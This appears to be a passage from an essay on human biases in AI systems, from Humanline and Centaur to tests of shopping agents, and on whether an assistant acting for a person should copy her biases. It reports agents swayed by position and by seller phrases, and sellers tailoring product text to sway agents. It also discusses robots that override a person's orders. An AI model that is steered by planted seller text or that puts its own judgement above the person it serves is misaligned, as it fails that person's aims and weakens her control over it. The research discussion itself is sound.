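Other researchers have since borrowed the formula. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to a model that generates images. In a user study that collected 300 judgements across three comparisons, people preferred this model's images to those of a DPO-trained model 69% of the time. In a small artificial test, a model trained with a curve that flattened only for gains avoided bad examples so strongly that it missed the good ones, while one trained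 with a curve that flattened only for losses failed to avoid some bad ones. The S-shaped curve gave the best balance, but Li and colleagues consider the choice of curve an open question. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) applies the same curve to control tasks such as moving a robot, using stretches of movement labelled safe or unsafe instead of answers labelled good or bad.

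### Humanline

KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, the decision weights by which people overrate small probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds them to explain why online training generally gives better results than offline training. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers and learns from their scores. This takes much longer than offline training, in which the model learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models.

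Liu and colleagues argue that people care about how likely they think a model is to produce each output. The ideal training data would therefore contain each output about as often as people expect it, with extreme outputs overrepresented. Answers newly generated by the model come closer to this than answers collected from elsewhere. They prove that when the frequencies in the data are close enough to the perceived ones, the data gives a close estimate of human utility.

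One way to imitate perceived frequencies is to discard some of the tokens, the words and parts of words that make up an answer. In the simplest version of their rule, a token survives with probability

(ratio / M)^γ,

where the ratio is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, M is an upper limit on that ratio, and gamma is the exponent from the decision-weight formula. Take a token whose ratio is a tenth of the limit. With a gamma of 1, which means no distortion, it survives 10% of the time. With 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains, it survives 25% of the time, so tokens that would seldom survive an undistorted draw turn up more often.

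PPO and a simpler relative, GRPO, use a step called clipping to keep training stable. Clipping limits how much a token can influence training once its ratio leaves a fixed range around 1. Liu and colleagues prove that clipping is a limiting case of a two-sided version of their rule, with fixed cut-offs in place of random ones, and therefore describe PPO and GRPO as already containing a human distortion of probability. The proof supports a weaker claim, because a random cut-off settles at a fixed value inside the permitted range only if the parameter corresponding to gamma grows without limit, and for most people gamma is below 1.

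Humanline makes two changes to an existing loss. Every few steps it replaces the reference model with the version of the model from one step earlier. It also clips every token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on following instructions, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4.1 as judge. Models trained online with DPO, KTO or GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of models trained offline. Applying the two changes to offline training on the same fixed data closed the gap for all three methods. The changed offline version of GRPO also ran more than six times as fast as online GRPO. However, the quarter of the answers that were least probable under the starting model gave much worse results than the rest.

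In the mathematics test, a program checked the answers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Online GRPO collects new answers at every training step. Collecting 64 times as many answers every 64 steps instead made ordinary GRPO perform significantly worse, even though the model saw the same amount of data. With the Humanline changes, this drop in performance disappeared, and the model solved 59.3% of the test problems on the first attempt, the same as with online training.

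### Psychology or optimisation

These results show that the formulas are useful for training, but they are weak evidence that the formulas describe the people who use the models. Kahneman and Tversky's curve came from choices about money. In KTO and Humanline, the gains and losses are changes in the logarithm of a probability, which people reading an answer don't see. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend to text. They assume it does because measuring how people perceive the probabilities of so many possible outputs would not be feasible.

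Most of Humanline's improvement comes from updating the reference model. Without that change, the method did about as badly as ordinary offline training. People's reference points also move, but engineers already update the reference model in online training for practical reasons. The argument about distorted probabilities applies to the clipping, which was needed only to close the rest of the gap. Liu and colleagues chose the cut-offs of 0.22 and 4.48 because they worked best, not from measurements of people.

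The mathematics result fits the psychological account least well, because whether a solution is correct does not depend on anyone's perception. Liu and colleagues reply that a model still reasons in language, which is a human creation. A simpler explanation is that both changes limit how much old data can alter a model that has since changed, which would help with mathematics as much as with conversation. The psychological account could also be partly right, and Liu and colleagues present it as complementary to existing technical explanations.

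The psychological account would have stronger support if settings measured in people trained better models than other settings do. The closest thing to such a test comes from KTO's weights, where the human-like setting did badly on reasoning. A developer can therefore use KTO for its practical advantages without taking a view on whether loss aversion is good for people or whether a machine should share it.

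### Centaur and the prediction of choices

In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on Centaur, a model designed to predict what people actually choose. They assembled a dataset called Psych-101, which covers over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote out each participant's session in plain English. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and the session up to that point.

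Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology, including versions of prospect theory. A model would get a log loss of 0.44 by always giving 64% probability to the option the person took, and 0.56 by always giving it 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. It could also predict behaviour in experiments with new cover stories, altered tasks and some entirely new kinds of problem. Training also made its internal activity correspond more closely to recordings of human brain activity.

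Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and most of the criticism concerns that claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour is evidence that a model works as they do. These objections matter less if Centaur is used only to predict what people will do.

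A more practical problem is that Centaur may imitate people poorly when it has none of their real choices to follow. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), which disputes that Centaur works across all domains, describes an experiment with it as a growing text to which the model adds one output at a time. Each output affects the next, so small errors can build up. In 2025 Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people well one step at a time, but that its behaviour departed systematically from theirs when it worked through tasks alone. An assistant that imitates its user would also have to work without the user's real choices to follow.

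Even perfect predictions of people's choices would not determine what an assistant should do. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem, the best prediction for a stranger is an 82% chance of choosing B over A and an 83% chance of choosing C over D, though no utility function is consistent with choosing both B and C. A predictor is scored on matching these proportions, which doesn't require identifying either choice as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it could predict Ruth's choices equally well whether she was pursuing her aims or failing to achieve them.

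A predictor also needs a rule for turning its probabilities into decisions. An assistant that takes whichever option most people would choose will pick both B and C every time, although only 61% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did so. It can make inconsistent choices more often than the people it copies, even when its predictions about them are exactly right.

### Biases in moral advice

Chatbots can also exaggerate human biases without any attempt to copy people, as Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when a moral rule conflicted with the better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger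 omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result.

In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung, Maier and Lieder varied the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both wordings, so they could give opposite advice on the same dilemma. People showed no such tendency. Both biases appeared again in a third study, in which the models and 491 people answered everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

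Some moral philosophers would defend a preference for inaction because they think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Advice that changes because the question contains the word "not" is much harder to defend. In their last study, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with and without the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. Developers therefore cannot assume that such biases come only from the human-written text a model learned from.

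### The decision model Jev

Biases may matter more in a system whose output goes straight to other software. TypeSafe AI's Jev takes a description of a situation and returns a choice or score with probabilities instead of text. The company calls it a "System One" model, after psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports on 41,500 responses collected from Jev in late September and early October 2026. For most of the biases, the study used both a famous psychology problem and an altered version, in case the original was in Jev's training data.

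Jev solved each of nine short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer correctly 500 times out of 500. It also resisted anchoring better than people do. Imperatrice and colleagues asked it to sentence a shoplifter after mentioning the total of two dice. Its average implied sentence was 0.3 months longer when the total was 9 than when it was 3. In an earlier study, the same change lengthened legal professionals' sentences by 2.5 months, about eight times as much.

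Jev did worse on the conjunction problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because everyone it describes also fits the first. Jev answered the well-known original correctly all 500 times but got an altered version wrong all 500 times, giving the wrong answer a probability of about 97%. Testing only the original would have missed this weakness. Across 30 further versions and 15,000 more responses, Jev was wrong 54% of the time. It was right every time on eleven of those versions and wrong every time on nine.

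On other problems, Jev's choices stayed almost the same while its probabilities moved.

| Change to the problem | Effect on Jev's choices | Effect on its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the outcomes as losses instead of gains, original version | Share choosing the safe option falls from 100% to 97% | Risky option gains 34 points |
| The same change, altered version | None: always the safe option | Risky option loses 11 points |
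| Mention money already spent on a project | None: always refuses to invest more | Investing gains 5 to 9 points |
| Reverse the order of two safety programmes | Share choosing the one that prevents more harm falls from 99.6% to 65.6% | That programme drops from 67% to 53% |

In the original study of gains and losses, the share of people choosing the safe option fell from 72% to 22%, so Jev's choices were far steadier than theirs. But software often acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if Jev's probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though Jev's preferred answer is the same.

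These results are less general than the number of responses suggests. Most biases had only two scenarios, and asking the same question 500 times mainly shows how consistently Jev answers it. The conjunction results, with 32 versions in all, are the best evidence of a general weakness. They also suggest that new wording could change the figures for the other biases a good deal.

### Shopping agents

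Experiments on shopping agents come closest to Ruth's situation, because the agent chooses for somebody else. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on choices between pairs of products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. The researchers varied the order in which the agent saw the products, and added phrases such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of them. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each. The figures below give the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a product.

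| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

People's sensitivity averaged about 7 points across the four columns, lower than any model's. Not every large number in the table is evidence of bias, although Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased. They had told the agents nothing about what the user wanted, and picking the better-rated or cheaper product is a sensible default. They fairly object that customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality, but an agent with little else to go on might still reasonably use them. The human averages may also hide strong individual preferences, because people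 who look for bargains and people who distrust cheap goods cancel each other out. The order effects are the clearest errors, since nobody benefits from buying whichever product the agent opened first.

Added phrases had more influence when the products were otherwise alike. When ratings and prices were equal, adding a phrase raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 53 percentage points. The most effective phrase was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. That would be useful information if true, but the agents had only the seller's page to judge it by.

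Telling an agent about the user helped, but the agent tended to overreact. When Cherep and colleagues told it that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the added phrases lost nearly all their effect. When they told it that the user valued such recommendations highly, it followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. If Ruth mentioned that she liked a bargain, an agent like this might buy her the cheapest watch in the shop.

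*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) includes tests in which AI agents chose among products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. Choosing any other product fails the user under almost any account of what she wants. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 72% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. The agents made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

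In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues placed eight products in two rows of four and randomly varied their positions, labels, prices and ratings. They then fitted the Boltzmann formula to the agents' choices, much as a value-learning machine would fit it to a person's. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's utility, while each unit of the logarithm of price took away 1.623. The top row was therefore worth a price increase by a factor of

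exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.1.

So an agent choosing for Ruth would be as likely to buy a watch for 840 in the top row as the same watch for 400 in the bottom row. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, being in the top row offset a price increase of only 17%. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%.

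All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand two. If the models had simply copied a human habit of looking at one part of the page, they should have agreed more closely. The position effects also remained when the agents received a plain list of products with no page layout. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce these effects, though telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price.

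These figures may not apply to models released since. The preferred row changed from the bottom to the top between a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and its official release. Sellers can exploit such biases while they last. When Allouah and colleagues had a language model tailor one product's description to a particular agent, without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the cases, and by as much as 24 percentage points.

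## Should a machine that acts for someone share that person's biases?

Shopping agents favour the top row of a page, though nobody designed them to and few people would defend the habit. It is less obvious that an assistant should be free of the biases of the person it acts for. A designer might copy those biases out of deference to that person, or because biases save effort, stubbornness helps in bargaining, or people work better with partners who fit their habits. All four reasons have some merit, but they mostly support something other than copying.

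### Deference

The argument from deference concerns the relation between an agent and its principal, the person it acts for.

1. An agent should choose as its principal would choose.
2. Ruth is loss-averse.
3. Therefore Ruth's assistant should be loss-averse.

Something like the opening premise already applies in medicine, where a person who decides for a patient should follow the patient's wishes. Human proxies often reinterpret or override those wishes under stress or conflict, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which examines AI agents in the same role. An assistant that acted on its own idea of what is good for Ruth, instead of hers, would make the same mistake.

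But "as its principal would choose" is ambiguous. It can mean what Ruth would do in the assistant's place, or what she would want the assistant to do. On the first reading, the conclusion follows, but the premise is implausible, because someone with a poor sense of direction doesn't want her driver to take wrong turns. On the second, the premise is plausible, but the conclusion follows only if Ruth wants her assistant to be loss-averse too.

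Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a person who knows what she wants and gives a robot an order at each step. The robot either obeys or does whatever looks best for her given all her orders so far. They proved that if the robot has a correct model of her, using its own judgement does at least as well on average as always obeying. The best robot obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake.

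Suppose Ruth tells her assistant each month which of two funds to buy. One is worth 1 to her and the other nothing, and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a beta of 1. She names the better fund 73% of the time, so an obedient assistant earns her 0.73 a month on average. Once the assistant has seen enough orders to know which fund she prefers, it can earn her 1 a month by ignoring the 27% of orders that name the worse fund.

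The people in this model make random errors, but loss aversion pushes Ruth the same way every time. So the assistant would overrule her refusals of the coin toss only if its designer had classed loss aversion as a mistake.

A robot that doesn't always obey can also lose its advantage over one that does if its list of things Ruth might care about is incomplete. If she sometimes names the second fund because it avoids tobacco companies, and the assistant records only returns, it will treat her scruples as errors. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features could do worse than obedient ones, while robots that tracked irrelevant extra features still did better. They suggest testing for missing features during a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, the robot also finds the reward function that best explains that order alone. If a different action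 often scores higher under that function, the robot's list probably lacks something she cares about, and it should keep obeying. A robot that used its first ten orders this way did better than an untested one when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

An assistant can also ask before it obeys. In a minimal model from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot that expects a person to err 10% of the time checks with the person twice before carrying out a command. Ruth would soon tire of being asked twice about every purchase.

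### What people want from a delegate

There is little direct evidence on whether people want machines to copy their mistakes. Horter and colleagues cite their earlier study, *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?* (2026), which found that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction over its literal wording. This counts against strict obedience, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should share a person's loss aversion, because Ruth may both say and mean that she wants to avoid losses.

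In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, received only a person's past choices, and another received only the instructions. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves, and any of the three sets of decisions could determine their bonus.

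The agent given past choices matched 74% of the person's new choices, the agent given written instructions matched 71%, and an agent with no information about the person matched 65%. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions. Both agents were worse at matching people whose earlier choices showed Allais-type patterns. Each additional pattern, out of a possible four, lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points with instructions and 2.6 with past choices.

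These scores measure how well an agent does what the person would do, not whether it does what she would want. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average" and then breaks her own rule when offered a sure payment. An agent that follows her instruction loses a point, though it may have done exactly what she asked. Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people struggling to put their preferences into words, and they found that instructions written by an AI from the same past choices matched 73%. But those instructions described what people had done, so we would expect them to predict what people did next.

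Modeling a bias did not clearly help even with predicting choices. A standard expected-utility model with random error matched 75% of the choices, although it leaves out the systematic preference for certainty seen in the Allais paradox. Prospect theory gave similar results.

When an agent saw both instructions and past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions rather than the past choices 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Whether an assistant acts on what Ruth says or on what she does may therefore depend on which company's model she uses. Designers also can't safely rely on users to pick the better method. Among participants for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% chose that agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

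Human delegates seem to be less loss-averse for other people than for themselves. In a large Danish experiment published in 2016, Ola Andersson, Håkan Holm, Jean-Robert Tyran and Erik Wengström found that people took more risk for someone else than for themselves when losses were possible, but not when losses were impossible. They suggest that loss aversion comes partly from emotions that weaken when the money belongs to someone else. Simple carelessness with other people's money doesn't seem to explain the result, because it should have appeared in the gambles without losses too.

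Tailoring an agent to its user matters more when the user is unusual. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person whose preferred action differs from the average by θ and an AI system that corrects for a share ρ of that difference. Her loss from poor tailoring is (1 − ρ)²θ², so a person three times as unusual loses nine times as much, and the model predicts that she will delegate less. But the model assumes that θ reflects her real preferences, so it supports tailoring the assistant to Ruth's caution only if that caution is a preference rather than a bias.

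People may be able to avoid the problem by making the final decision themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. Many wanted AI to do large parts of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. The assistant could then recommend the coin toss, and Ruth could still refuse it.

### One toss or ten

The premise that Ruth is loss-averse is also less definite than it looks, because its effect depends on how often she counts her gains and losses. If she counts losses double, a single toss that wins 120 or loses 100 is worth −40 to her. Now let the assistant put ten independent tosses together and report only the total. The average total is 100, and losing totals, weighted by their probabilities, contribute 97.7. Counting these losses a second time leaves

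100 − 97.7 = +2.3,

so she would accept the ten tosses as a package, with no change in her loss aversion.

In 1963 Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin toss that would win 200 dollars or lose 100, but offered to take a hundred of them. Samuelson thought this was inconsistent, because someone who ranks gambles by expected utility, and would refuse one toss at every level of wealth the series could bring, must refuse the whole series. A loss-averse person who looks only at the total can accept the series. An assistant that handles Ruth's investments over many years therefore can't just copy her loss aversion. Its designer has to decide whether it should add up the results after each investment or once a year. Her habit of judging each offer separately may only reflect how the offers reach her.

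If Ruth has seen the total and still says she hates every loss, the assistant has good reason to refuse the tosses, because it would be serving a preference she stands by. It wouldn't need to be loss-averse itself, any more than a cook needs to dislike onions to leave them out.

### Economy of effort

Another defence of biases is that thinking takes time. On the resource-rational account, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, the best way for a person to decide is the mental shortcut that maximises

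expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of the time and effort,

among the shortcuts her brain can carry out. If a bias is part of the best shortcut, someone might infer that a machine deciding for her should have it too.

Anchoring can be a bias worth keeping. Suppose a person's first guess at a price is off by 40, each round of thought halves the remaining error, and the effort of each round is as bad for her as an error of 2. Error and effort then total 11 after three rounds (5 + 6), 10.5 after four (2.5 + 8), and 11.25 after five (1.25 + 10). She should therefore stop after four, even though her answer is still 2.5 too close to her first guess.

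In two experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted their estimates less when the time penalty was high and more when the error penalty was high. This supports the view that anchoring is an efficient trade-off between time and accuracy. The same explanation is harder to test for biases in general, because a theorist who can choose the penalties and available shortcuts afterwards can make many biases look efficient.

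Even if a bias is efficient for Ruth, it doesn't follow that her assistant should share it, because the best shortcut depends on what thinking costs. If each round costs a machine 0.01 instead of 2, it should continue for eleven rounds, which leaves an error of about 0.02. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu made a similar argument in 2018 about people's tendency to overweight extreme outcomes. Someone who can imagine only a few outcomes benefits from including the most important ones, but a machine can list both outcomes of Ruth's coin toss and weight them correctly. Horter and colleagues likewise argue that language models do not face the limits of time and resources that make such shortcuts useful to people.

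Machines have limits of their own. Computing costs money, some decisions have deadlines, and a language model can take in only so much text at once. By Lieder and Griffiths's standard, a machine should use whatever shortcuts suit those limits, and its shortcuts would match Ruth's only by coincidence.

Some human shortcuts work for reasons unrelated to how slowly people think. Ruth may refuse every investment a stranger offers because strangers with good investments seldom need to look for her. Her assistant has the same reason to refuse if it knows no more about the seller than she does. Ruth's attention also remains limited, so a simple rule she can check may serve her better than a slightly more profitable one she can't understand.

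### Bargaining and commitment

People sometimes gain from a refusal that looks irrational at the time. The standard example is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first tested in 1982. A proposer offers a division of a sum, say 10 units, and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept an offer of 1 unit, but many people refuse such offers. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers.

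A proposer who is dividing 10 units and wants as much money as possible will offer 1 if he knows that the agent accepts anything. If he knows that it refuses less than 4, he will offer 4 and keep 6. The agent's readiness to refuse earns the person it acts for 3 more units, and the agent never has to refuse. This seems to be a reason for a machine that bargains for someone to share the human resentment of low offers.

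This works only if the rule is visible. A proposer who doesn't know about it will offer 1, and the agent will refuse and get nothing, which is worse than accepting. He doesn't need to be certain, though. Suppose he gives a probability q to facing an agent that refuses less than 4, and otherwise expects one that accepts anything. Offering 4 leaves him 6 for sure, and offering 1 leaves him 9 with probability 1 − q. He should offer 4 if

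6 > 9 × (1 − q),

that is, if q is above one third.

The proposer must also believe that the agent will follow the rule when refusing costs money. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make this kind of commitment credible in people. In his example, someone considers stealing a 200-dollar briefcase from an owner who would lose 300 dollars in earnings by going to court. The thief has nothing to fear from an owner who thinks only about money, but he will leave the briefcase alone if he knows that the owner would be angry enough to sue anyway. Anger can work as a commitment because people can't easily switch it off and it shows in their faces and behaviour.

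Software can credibly threaten to refuse low offers without feeling anger or having a face to show it. A designer can write the rule "refuse less than 4" into an agent, publish it, and let an outside body confirm that the agent runs it. The threshold doesn't have to match the human one, since a proposer who cares only about money would give 9 to an agent that credibly refused anything less. The strategic argument therefore supports whichever rule brings the best offers, and people's resentment is at most a rough guide to what other people will tolerate.

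An assistant's refusal is less credible if its user keeps the final decision. If Ruth can accept an offer after her assistant has refused it, a seller who knows this will make his low offer and wait for her. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on trading chips, one kind of AI delegate acted for its user, who could not veto its decisions. That would help make a commitment credible, but the experimenters hid from the other players whether anyone was using AI, so those players could not have known the delegate's rules and responded to them.

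What an agent reveals also matters. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a user's behalf, has a simulated opponent that changes its concessions by fixed rules when an agent reveals its user's limits or weaknesses. Researchers can therefore calculate how much the user loses when the agent discloses the worst deal the user would accept. In the ultimatum game, an agent that announced a firm minimum of 4 would gain 3 units, but it would lose them if it admitted that its owner would be content with 1.

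Two stubborn agents can leave both their owners with nothing. This happens if a proposer's agent never gives more than 3 and the responder's agent never takes less than 4, although almost any division would have been better for both owners. It happens more often as more designers adopt such rules. Suppose agents meet in pairs to divide 10 units. Stubborn agents insist on 6, while flexible ones settle for 4 against a stubborn agent and 5 against each other. Two stubborn agents get nothing. The first few stubborn agents average nearly 6, so other designers copy them until a fifth of all agents are stubborn. Both kinds then average 4.8, which is less than the 5 each would get if every agent were flexible.

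Agents chosen in advance can also help a group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a game in which players must reach a common target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when players selected a ready-made agent or programmed one beforehand, perhaps because they settled on a plan before the game began. But according to the same review, delegation can make people more selfish and lead to cheating.

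A 2018 study by Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues gives better support for building a human trait into machines. They trained groups of learning agents in two games where selfish agents tend to ruin a shared resource. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody spends time clearing a polluted river, which earns nothing directly. The researchers gave some agents inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards, using a formula adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Agents that disliked being ahead learned to clean the river, while agents that disliked being behind helped preserve the apples by penalising those who picked too many.

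In these games, inequity aversion worked partly by giving agents an immediate reason to do things that paid off only much later, which are hard to learn by ordinary methods. The agents also had to be able to observe one another's rewards, and the benefit went to the group. An assistant that felt bad about getting Ruth a better deal than the other side would be a poor negotiator for her, especially against agents without such scruples. Inequity aversion can also be consistent, so its success is not evidence that machines benefit from inconsistent preferences. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) judges agents that bargain for firms by whether they advance the firms' economic interests, not by whether they bargain like people. That seems the right standard for Ruth's assistant too, with her wider aims in place of profit.

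### Working alongside people

A machine that works with people has to cope with how they behave. In 2019 Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves played very well together but much worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents trained with such a program did better, and a study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

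Machines work better when they fit people, but they can do that without sharing people's biases. The successful agents learned to earn as many points as possible beside a model of a person, rather than to copy people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues found that the gains came from adapting to the human's play. If a person always goes round the left side of the counter, a good partner goes round the right, because if it imitated her, they would get in each other's way.

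Copying people is sometimes the best way for a machine to adapt. Everyone benefits if a self-driving car keeps to the same side of the road as human drivers, and a partner who behaves in familiar ways is easier to predict. But the reason to copy in those cases is that it works, and a designer can check case by case whether it does.

An agent may not need a detailed model of human play. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues trained agents for the same game with a varied set of artificial partners, including unskilled ones from early in training, and used no human data. These agents did better with people than agents trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred them. Training with many kinds of partner may be safer than relying on one imperfect model. Carroll, Shah and colleagues had found that an agent that planned its moves in advance benefited from a model of its partner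 only when the model was exact.

### Ruth's savings

The assistant can't decide by deference alone whether to copy Ruth's choice to save on the first of the month or her choice to withdraw the money on the tenth. It should still make the withdrawal when she orders it, because she may have a bill it doesn't know about, and it could ask her once whether she is sure.

If someone takes money out of her savings because drawing up a budget is tedious and the savings are the easiest money to reach, her reason doesn't apply to her assistant, which can draw up the budget for her with almost no effort.

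Ruth has nobody to bargain with here except, in a sense, herself ten days later. A firm rule could help her save as she intended, as it did for the Philippine bank's clients who chose to lock their accounts. Such a rule resists her present bias instead of copying it, but it would bind her only if she agreed to it on the first and could not cancel it on the tenth. If the assistant were known to release money on the tenth, every shop would know when to send its offers.

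To choose the right account for her, the assistant has to know that she is impatient, but it doesn't have to be impatient itself or approve of the withdrawal. Suppose one account pays 2 more a month than another but charges 10 for early withdrawal, and the assistant puts the chance of a withdrawal at 57%, as in the earlier model of her present bias. The first account would then cost her 0.57 × 10 − 0.43 × 2, or about 4.8 a month on average, so the assistant should choose the second. If it expected her to keep to her plan, it would choose the first.

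## Inconsistent choices and the measurement of welfare

An assistant can forecast Ruth's withdrawals and pick an account to suit them without knowing whether she is better off saving the 300 or spending it. Economists usually approach such questions with a preference-satisfaction theory of welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defines this kind of theory as one in which people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. This approach appeals to designers because it leaves the user to decide what a good life is. But if the user's preferences change with how a choice is presented, a machine told to maximise her welfare has no fixed target.

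In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler had some students choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Other students were given the mug and asked at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The choosers' median implies that a student is better off with $5 than with a mug, while the sellers' median implies the opposite. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) note in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the gap would be very hard to justify, but that this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

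Some mistakes are easier to identify. Energy companies sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and his co-authors accept that this is a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs whatever the customer's tastes. There is no comparable ranking of mugs and money, or of saving and spending, that is independent of tastes.

### Counting only unambiguous choices

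The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious solution in 2007 and 2009. They separate the options in each choice from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the time of day or the order of items on a menu. These conditions can influence the choice, but the analyst considers them irrelevant to welfare. Bernheim and Rangel count option x as unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. If all her choices are consistent, this rule gives the same ranking as revealed preference.

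The rule cannot produce a cycle, even for someone whose choices form one. Take a person who picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Offered all three, she has to pick something, say A. She has then chosen A when C was available, so C is no longer unambiguously better than A. The rule still ranks A above B and B above C, but it does not rank A against C. More generally, if the rule did produce a cycle, she would never choose any option in it when the one ranked above it was available. She would then be unable to choose anything when offered the whole group.

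In Ruth's case, the ancillary condition is the date. She chooses saving on the first of the month and spending on the tenth, so the rule ranks neither option above the other.

The rule would give a verdict if her preference were stronger. Suppose she has the present bias of the earlier example, with a beta of 0.7, makes no random errors, and values spending at 1. On the first, she saves if saving is worth more than 1. On the tenth, she leaves the money alone only if 0.7 times the value of saving is more than 1, so saving must be worth more than about 1.43. The rule therefore ranks saving higher if it is worth more than about 1.43, ranks spending higher if saving is worth less than 1, and gives no verdict in between. With a beta of 0.9, the range without a verdict would shrink to between 1 and about 1.11.

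An assistant that followed this rule would have no reason based on Ruth's welfare to slow or encourage her withdrawals. It would still move her money to an account with higher interest and otherwise identical terms if she would choose that account whatever the date.

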